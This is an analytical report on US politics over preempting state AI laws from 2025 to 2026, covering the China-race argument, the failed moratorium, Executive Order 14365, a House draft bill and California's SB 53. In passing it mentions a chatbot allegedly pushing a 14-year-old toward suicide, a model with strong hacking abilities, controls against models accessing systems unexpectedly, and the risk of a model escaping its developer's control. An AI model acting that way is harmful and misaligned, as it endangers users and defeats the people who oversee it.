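The people who wrote the Plan also had their own reasons to dislike state AI laws. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the Plan's main drafter. In April 2025 he co-wrote an article for the R Street Institute on how state AI rules threatened "innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation". Like Trump's objections to Biden's order, these concerns do not depend on China.

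In *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast discussion in August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz listed China's rapid progress among the reasons the debate had shifted from pausing AI to winning the race. They were close to the events, but their firm had promoted that explanation for two years and had a motive to believe it. China's progress may well have made deregulation easier to defend. It is much less likely that, without that progress, the White House would have welcomed state safety laws.

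Companies mainly used the China argument as a new justification for requests they had already made, and the administration already wanted fewer rules. The argument probably did not drive the Plan's clauses on state laws, which do not mention China and gave OpenAI much less than it had asked for. Anthropic also used the rivalry to argue for government testing, but the White House made it voluntary for developers.

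## The moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, May to July 2025

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would only have discouraged enforcement, and the Senate removed it three weeks before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Supporters argued throughout that the moratorium would help America beat China, but they relied at least as much on complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Most opponents were concerned about children, musicians and broadband.

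### The "learning period"

*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a moratorium in May 2024 and called it a "learning period". He modeled it on a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access and placing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. In testimony to Congress that June, seven months before DeepSeek released R1, Thierer (2024) said that lighter AI policy would also strengthen America's "geopolitical security".

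Thierer (2025) made a fuller case to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He wrote that a pause would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and give legislators time to find out which problems needed new rules. Neither benefit depends on China, but he told the committee to act promptly because of the competition with China. He quoted its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, who had said in March that America had to "win the battle against China" and could not do so if it regulated like Europe or California.

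Thierer's proposal was in some ways more balanced than the one Congress took up. He wanted to limit new federal AI rules as well as state ones, and to leave older laws alone. He supported the House version even though it put no limit on federal rules and would have frozen AI laws that states had already passed.

### The Senate hearing of 8 May

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 8 May called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He offered senators a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and European "command and control". He cited the internet boom of the 1990s as proof that freedom worked, and credited the boom partly to the 1998 tax moratorium. But the boom he described had begun more than two years before Congress passed that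 law, which covered only taxes and left states free to protect consumers online.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to "win against China". She proposed to do it by funding research, chip factories and electricity, and by having a federal agency adopt technical standards. She later led the Democratic campaign against the moratorium. Other senators used the race with China to argue for natural gas, faster building permits and an end to Trump's cuts to scientific research. Both parties used the race to support so many different policies that it could hardly settle what to do about state laws.

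Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked the Senate for regulation two years earlier, told Cruz that requiring officials to approve models before release would be "disastrous". He argued that people would use better products from elsewhere if rules held American ones back. As an example of delay, he said new OpenAI features often reached the European Union late because of a long process there. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. SB 1047, Cruz's American example, would not have required such approval either. Cruz also described that bill as "overwhelmingly defeated", although only Newsom's veto had stopped it.

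Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, combined the complaint about a patchwork of state rules with the China argument. She put the American lead over China at about six months and asked Altman how that patchwork would affect it. He said he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules, and that several of the bills under discussion "will slow us down". He wanted one light federal framework, much as OpenAI had in its Action Plan submission. None of the other witnesses disagreed.

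When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal." Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 model showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Altman may have believed both, since he also told Cruz that the lead was not large.

Another senator asked each witness to say in five words what they needed from the government to win the race. They mentioned electricians, education, easier construction, supply chains and policies to help them "run faster". None named state AI laws, though Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave had asked earlier for consistent rules across jurisdictions. Brad Smith of Microsoft said his biggest permitting problem was a federal wetlands permit, which took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for state and local permits.

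Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year learning period for comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was "not sure what a 10 year learning period means" but that a single federal approach sounded good, and the other witnesses broadly agreed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

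### A ten-year ban in the House budget bill

Three days later, Guthrie published his committee's part of the Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise government computer systems with AI. It also barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems".

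Democrats on the committee tried and failed to remove the ban. On 14 May the committee approved its part of the bill by 30 votes to 24, along party lines (The Markup, *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025). Guthrie said the ban was necessary to deal with the patchwork. He also said it would protect the $500 million project from state laws that "can jeopardize our technological leadership" (quoted in IAPP, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*).

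Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the committee that nobody believed AI should go unregulated and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". He and other supporters said Congress would write a federal law and lift the ban early, according to *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. But the ban did not require Congress to do either. Opponents pointed out that Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law or much regulation of social media.

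A week after the vote, the committee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said heavy-handed rules would give AI leadership to China. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer warned that European and state rules together would undercut America's efforts to stay ahead of China. His testimony came too late to influence the committee's vote, but his earlier writing may have influenced it.

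Thierer gave more space to the cost to start-ups. He asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. His complaint was reasonable, but like the Business Roundtable's complaint about state privacy laws, it was more about the cost of selling products nationwide than the race to build the best models.

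Concern about a patchwork of state laws was enough to persuade some Democrats without the argument about China. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a broad AI law in 2024, worried that differing state rules would hurt innovation and competition. He supported a moratorium, though his spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years.

Before the bill reached the full House, Republicans exempted state laws that carried criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which covers almost any commercial product. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried again to remove the ban but lost in the House Rules Committee. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

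### Why Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money

Senate rules shaped the next version. Republicans held 53 seats, seven short of what they needed to overcome a filibuster, so they were using budget reconciliation, which allows certain budget bills to pass by simple majority. Under its Byrd Rule, senators can remove any provision whose effect on federal spending or revenue is "merely incidental" to its policy aims. A ban on enforcing state laws has no direct effect on the federal budget, as Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) explained. Obernolte had tried to satisfy the rule by arguing that the ban protected the $500 million for government computers, but that was a weak connection to the budget.

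Cruz's version, published on 5 June, turned the ban into a condition for federal funding. States would have to suspend their AI laws for ten years to receive certain grants. He attached the condition to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending fast internet access, and added $500 million for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

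Cruz's staff explained a revised version of the moratorium in a Senate Commerce Committee fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. They wrote that unless Congress acted soon, America risked "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China". They also warned against a patchwork of state laws and against European regulation, and called the ban an entirely voluntary "temporary pause". Only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million would have to suspend their AI laws.

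Cantwell and many outside groups disputed this, arguing that the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk. Cruz's plan had a weakness under either reading. If Cruz was right, an average state stood to lose about $10 million, and California, whose rules most worried the moratorium's supporters, could easily have refused its share and kept its laws. If Cantwell was right, the pressure was real, but much of it would fall on rural states that needed broadband, many of them Republican. Axios reported that tying the moratorium to the grants had "backfired" because it brought in new opponents.

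### Who opposed it and why

Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists state laws that the House and Senate versions could affect. They include bans on software that helps landlords set rents, a Montana law that lets candidates sue over fake election videos, and privacy laws in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling. Guthrie's Kentucky and Cruz's Texas are among the 17. Cantwell was campaigning against the moratorium, and she acknowledged that some of the effects were uncertain. Few of the laws on her list govern how companies build advanced models, though California's requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Montana law, for example, seems unlikely to help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones.

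State officials of both parties objected to losing these laws. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term. So did 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. A press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The governors' main complaint was about states' right to protect their residents, so an argument about national competitiveness did not answer it.

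Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that a moratorium without federal rules would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Musicians had a particular interest in Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act, so the moratorium was a local issue for Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

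### The deal with Blackburn

Blackburn was the most outspoken Republican opponent in the Senate, so Cruz negotiated with her over the last weekend of June. They agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt some state laws, including the ELVIS Act and laws on child safety. Cruz said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

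Critics noticed that even a law in an exempt category could lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could presumably argue that almost any effective child-safety rule did so. Groups that opposed the moratorium told Blackburn that the wording endangered Tennessee's protections.

Blackburn withdrew on the evening of Monday 30 June. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said she would not block state laws until Congress had passed its own online safety and privacy rules that would override them. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium.

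### The vote of 99 to 1

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a session on amendments to the budget bill that lasted more than a day. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

The result greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it even though he had written it. All 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, so the amendment to remove it needed only four Republican votes. Once Blackburn had left the deal, Cruz withdrew his compromise. His Republican colleagues then had no reason to defend an unpopular clause that was going to lose, especially since it complicated a tax bill they badly wanted. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes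 the defeat to a "small rebellion" by a handful of Republicans.

Cruz said the five-year version would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the agreement. He had an interest in saying so, but an opponent of the moratorium, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive. The Senate's real split was probably close to even, and a slightly better offer to Tennessee might have changed the result.

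As the vote approached, Cruz came to use China mainly to discredit his opponents. He listed those who he said "hated the moratorium", starting with China, followed by Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien report no evidence of Chinese opposition and note that Cruz left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had fought him.

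Industry groups again made both main arguments. Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project told Axios that innovation would disappear under red tape and that "China will be the one that benefits". Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association spoke of start-ups lost in a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws. Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption, and supporters tried again before the end of the year.

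### Murphy's reply to the China argument

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, made the most direct attack on the China argument. In a June essay, he called it a "fraud" that companies were committing for profit, Axios reported. When he visited Silicon Valley in March, according to an aide, companies and investors told him that anything was worth it to beat China. Murphy concluded that they were mostly competing with one another.

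Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* quotes Senator Chris Murphy writing that he wanted "to beat China in the race for advanced AI" but "not at any cost." He thought that if AI destroyed jobs and harmed consumers while the government did nothing, it wouldn't matter who reached AGI first. In a speech during a congressional trip to Europe, he added that Beijing would be glad to see mass unemployment, fake videos and lonely young people weaken America. He said regulation "isn't a gift to China" but a way to manage AI's growth so that America wins, according to his office's *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*.

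Murphy judged success by the health of the whole country, while the people he was answering judged it by who had the best models. His argument is strong for the laws the moratorium would have frozen, because rules on deepfakes and chatbots for children can protect Americans without slowing the leading laboratories much. It is weaker against someone who fears, as Amodei does, that a lead in AI could become a permanent military advantage, because a society that managed AI well could still lose that contest. Murphy also offered no evidence that regulation would speed up American AI.

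Brad Smith of Microsoft had given a more practical reason for having some rules at the May hearing. The United States never adopted a national privacy law, he said, so most large American companies ended up following Europe's rules even at home. If America wanted other countries to accept its approach to AI, it needed some rules too, because "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". Smith wanted light rules and supported giving the federal government the lead, so he did not side with Murphy on state laws. But he was describing how regulation could help American companies sell abroad, and he thought worldwide adoption would decide the race.

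### How the ban got through the House

Party and general attitudes to regulation explain the House vote on the ban better than fear of China does. Guthrie had been linking light regulation to beating China since March, and the Republicans on his committee voted for the ban after debating it at length. But the Democrats on the committee also knew about the competition with China, and all of them voted no. Thierer's plan was also a year old by then, and its main justifications, the patchwork of state laws and the success of the early internet, would have appealed to Republicans even without the China argument.

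The other explanation, which fits the full House vote much better, is that the ban passed because it was inside a bill that Republicans felt they had to pass. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final text was 1,037 pages long and reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., leaving members about eight hours to read it. Republicans argued among themselves about tax cuts, spending and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted in June that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had. She told a hearing that she thought she was "voting on taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported.

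Greene was partly to blame for not knowing about the moratorium. Democrats had objected to it repeatedly, including during the floor debate, and The New York Times noted that legislators often find it convenient to blame a bill's length for votes they regret. But the bill had passed the House by one vote, so her threat to oppose it if the moratorium came back from the Senate was serious. If she had made that threat in May, Republican leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium rather than risk losing Trump's tax cuts.

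Cruz put China in the title of his fact sheet, so the argument was at least as prominent in the Senate as in the House. But senators had weeks to examine the clause and could vote on it separately from the tax cuts, while governors and parents had time to organise against it. The threat to broadband money was also new, which makes the two chambers harder to compare. Still, the China argument did not win over the few Republicans whom Cruz needed, and to change Blackburn's mind he offered protection for children and musicians.

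The moratorium passed the House mainly because it was part of the budget bill, and probably not because of the China argument. The argument did help Guthrie and Cruz justify a policy they also wanted because of the patchwork of state laws. In the Senate, the moratorium faced its own vote, and the China argument was not enough to save it.

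## The defence bill, the executive order of December 2025 and what followed

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to stop states from regulating AI, this time through the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He presented it as a way to beat China, though most of its instructions concern ideological bias, interstate commerce or the patchwork of state laws. In 2026 some members of Congress offered binding federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws, and the China argument became narrower.

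### The attempt to use the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the American military. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so legislators like to attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd Rule, which had led Ted Cruz to tie the moratorium to broadband grants, doesn't apply to this bill, so supporters of preemption could have written a plain ban. But the defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its contents had to be acceptable to some Democrats.

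Feiner reports in *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill* that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill after Trump called for a single federal standard. Trump warned in a social media post that China could catch up without one. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that he would also have accepted a separate bill. Major AI developers supported a federal standard, and David Sacks led a last-minute push to include preemption in the defence bill.

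Democrats objected at once. A letter to congressional leaders, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) on 26 November, opposed both the defence bill plan and a related executive order that the White House was preparing. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that several Republican legislators and governors also opposed the plan, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had regretted voting for the first moratorium. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

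If the China argument could have got preemption through Congress, a defence bill was the natural place for it, because the members who write that bill spend much of their time on the Chinese military. But fear of China did not separate the supporters of preemption from its opponents. Hawley, one of the Senate's fiercest critics of China, opposed the plan.

### What Trump ordered

The White House had already drafted an executive order as an alternative. The draft leaked in November, and Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold it back while they worked on the defence bill. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs several agencies to act against state AI laws.

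The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and pick out those the task force should challenge. At a minimum, he had to list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could cover AI safety laws, which often require companies to disclose information.

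States with laws on the list would lose "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in the summer. These funds are for purposes other than building networks, and the condition applies only as far as federal law allows. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that had already passed an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law for as long as it received the money.

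The order also gave instructions to two independent regulators. The head of the Federal Communications Commission had to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.

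Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. Their proposal had to spare state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions answered some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium in July, but they apply only to the proposal for Congress. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Lutnick from listing one.

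A president cannot preempt state law alone, so most of the order's effect depends on Congress or on the courts, where the Justice Department is far from certain to win. A state law is not invalid simply because it affects business elsewhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. Judges also don't have to accept an FTC policy statement as the correct reading of a statute. Trump acknowledged part of this in the order, writing that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

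The order could still work as a threat. A legislator who doesn't know whether a bill will get the state sued and cost it a federal grant may decide not to pursue it.

### Trump's reasons at the signing and in the order

At the signing, Trump said that the AI race would have only one winner, either the United States or China. He did not name China in the order itself, but wrote in its opening section that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

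He then complained that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes that is hardest on start-ups, increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders. As an example of bias, he cited a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms and said it might force models to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. Only the complaint about the patchwork has much to do with the speed of American AI development.

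| Part of the order | Does it mention a race or rivals? | Main reasons in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes, "adversaries" and the "AI race" | The race, the patchwork, ideological bias, interstate commerce |
| Policy | Indirectly, "global AI dominance" | American leadership |
| Lawsuits | No | Interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations |
| List of onerous laws | No | Altered "truthful outputs", unconstitutional disclosure duties |
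| Broadband money and other grants | No | Fragmented state rules |
| Communications Commission standard | No | A single disclosure rule |
| FTC statement | No | Altered "truthful outputs" |
| Proposal to Congress | No | A uniform federal policy |

The operative parts of the order don't mention China, but that is weak evidence by itself. Government lawyers need grounds a judge can accept, and a court can't strike down a state law because a foreign country is catching up. However, Trump could have told Lutnick to look for the laws that most delayed American developers. Instead, he told him to look for laws that made models less truthful, which the administration would object to just as much if China had no AI industry.

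The administration was also inconsistent about the race with China. Three days before signing the order, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which Anthropic had wanted to keep from being sold there. An administration that mainly feared losing a small lead would have been more reluctant to sell the chips than to tolerate Colorado's law.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes the order as the result of months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and venture capital investors. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser at least as hostile to China as Sacks, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

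### Conservative and liberal replies

Five days after the signing, the conservative Heritage Foundation published a commentary that used the China argument to defend state protections. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) accepted that America was in a race but argued that winning depended on who used AI as well as on who developed it first. She wrote that China's government can order people to adopt AI, while America has to persuade them. She cited findings that 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. In another survey, 81% said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use. She argued that removing state protections would therefore slow adoption and help China.

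Her argument is strongest for rules that ordinary users would notice, such as protections for children who talk to chatbots. It is harder to believe that many people are waiting for a law on catastrophic risk before they use AI at work. Trust surveys are also a poor guide to behaviour, since huge numbers of Americans took up chatbots when there was little regulation. If 83% of Chinese people already view AI favourably, their government has little need to compel them to use it.

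Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and then preempt the state laws that conflicted with them. She opposed removing the state laws without replacing them, and cited a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19% supported it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders were more suspicious of preemption's supporters. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, published on the day of the signing, Sanders and Schneier (2025) attributed the push for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". They argued that conservatives see state rules as a restriction on freedom, companies want to avoid the cost, and the race with China turns both concerns into a matter of national interest. They added that companies could use the same argument to ask for energy subsidies and federal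 bailouts. They also noted a partisan motive, since Vance had argued for preemption as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

This list is plausible, but Sanders and Schneier inferred the motives from public arguments and didn't try to separate them. They answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by pointing out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation. But the main American safety rules for those products are federal and often override state ones, so the examples support a national standard at least as well as they support state experiments. Their better point was that the largest AI companies already comply with European rules much heavier than anything the states have passed.

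### Lawsuits, grants and the White House framework

AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists the Justice Department's task force among the results of the order. Colorado, the only state that Trump had singled out, also faced a private challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. A June paper from WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, cites the case.

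Colorado has since replaced its discrimination law with a less demanding one that businesses prefer, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The order and the lawsuit may have sped up the change. But Governor Jared Polis had been uneasy about the law since he signed it in 2024, and legislators had postponed it months before Trump's order, so Colorado would probably have weakened it anyway.

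Other states acted despite the threat to grants. In 2026, Illinois passed a law on frontier models that requires outside audits, which goes further than California's or New York's law. In June, all three states' safety laws were still standing.

On 20 March the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had called for. Kim (2026), in *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*, summed it up as a plan that starts with keeping the states out. It covered seven areas, including child protection, free speech, jobs and preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues observed in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal spoke of winning "the AI race" but gave few details and left conflicts between its aims unresolved. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reads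 both the order and the proposal as part of a policy of prevailing in the race, "particularly against China". That fairly describes how the administration talked, though it doesn't settle why officials chose these measures.

### The draft Great American AI Act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously. Some discussed requiring government approval before release, as for new medicines. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews of new models, the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice the company had to withdraw it from the public. The administration had temporarily turned a legal tool associated with holding China back into a licensing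 system for an American developer. Bullock argued that the episode showed why Congress needed to write proper rules.

A bipartisan group in the House had just proposed an AI bill. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that she decided to act because of Mythos.

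The draft's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety requirements could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

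Each developer would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget would rise from $15 million a year to $100 million. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules and receive the confidential reports, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said this would turn the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, while overriding California's rules on summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

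Bullock thought this was the best federal plan for frontier models so far but would do more harm than good as written. Licensing would address a weakness in the Illinois law, under which companies choose and pay their own auditors and have a reason to pick the least troublesome. But the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

His larger objection was that the ban on state laws could apply much more broadly than its sponsors intended. Courts have often looked at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court held that California could not ban the sale of certain meat, because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated, a power federal law reserved for the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could obey it only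 by training their models differently. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum.

### What happened to the China argument

The draft is a useful test of the China argument. If safety rules would make the US lose the AI race to China, people who make that argument should worry about federal audits with fines of $1 million a day at least as much as about the state laws those audits would replace.

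Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was the only one of the draft's six sponsors to mention China in the statements accompanying *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. She was supporting a bill that would bind the leading developers, so she was objecting to the number of rules. Obernolte spoke only of continuing "to lead the world". His article with Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), argued that America should set its own AI standards because other nations were shaping standards around their own interests.

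The broader argument continued elsewhere. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that in September, after several industry leaders had given grim warnings about AI, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on developing it because "we will lose our edge to China". In the same remarks he said that the laboratories should slow down if they wanted to. A voluntary slowdown would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so Johnson's real objection seems to have been to compulsion.

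### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump chose voluntary pledges, and on 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump still framed AI as a race with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he turned down cooperation with Beijing on AI safety even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

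The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

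Outside audits were among the main duties in the House draft. The administration has now asked for them through a voluntary agreement, without the licences or fines. Such an agreement also can't preempt state laws. The administration evidently doesn't believe that audits alone would make the United States lose the race with China.

### Preemption after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Congress has still not passed a general preemption of state AI laws, and a moratorium that offers nothing in return now has little chance. But Trump can veto any new law, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes the veto threat will push Democrats towards lighter rules. Smith (2026), in *What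 the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any deal would probably resemble the one in the House draft, which trades preemption for binding federal rules.

The China argument was not enough to get preemption into the defence bill. It helped Trump justify the December order but was probably not the reason for it, because companies wanted the order to cut their costs and the administration disliked state rules on bias. Once federal rules were on offer, some who had made the argument asked only for a single set of rules, which is compatible with AI safety regulation.

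## State safety laws that passed despite the argument

While Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI, two Democratic governors signed safety laws for frontier models. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December. Both laws were less strict than their sponsors had proposed. By then technology investors had created a $100 million campaign fund to fight such laws, and in 2026 the fund opposed the RAISE Act sponsor's run for Congress.

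### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the final text, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

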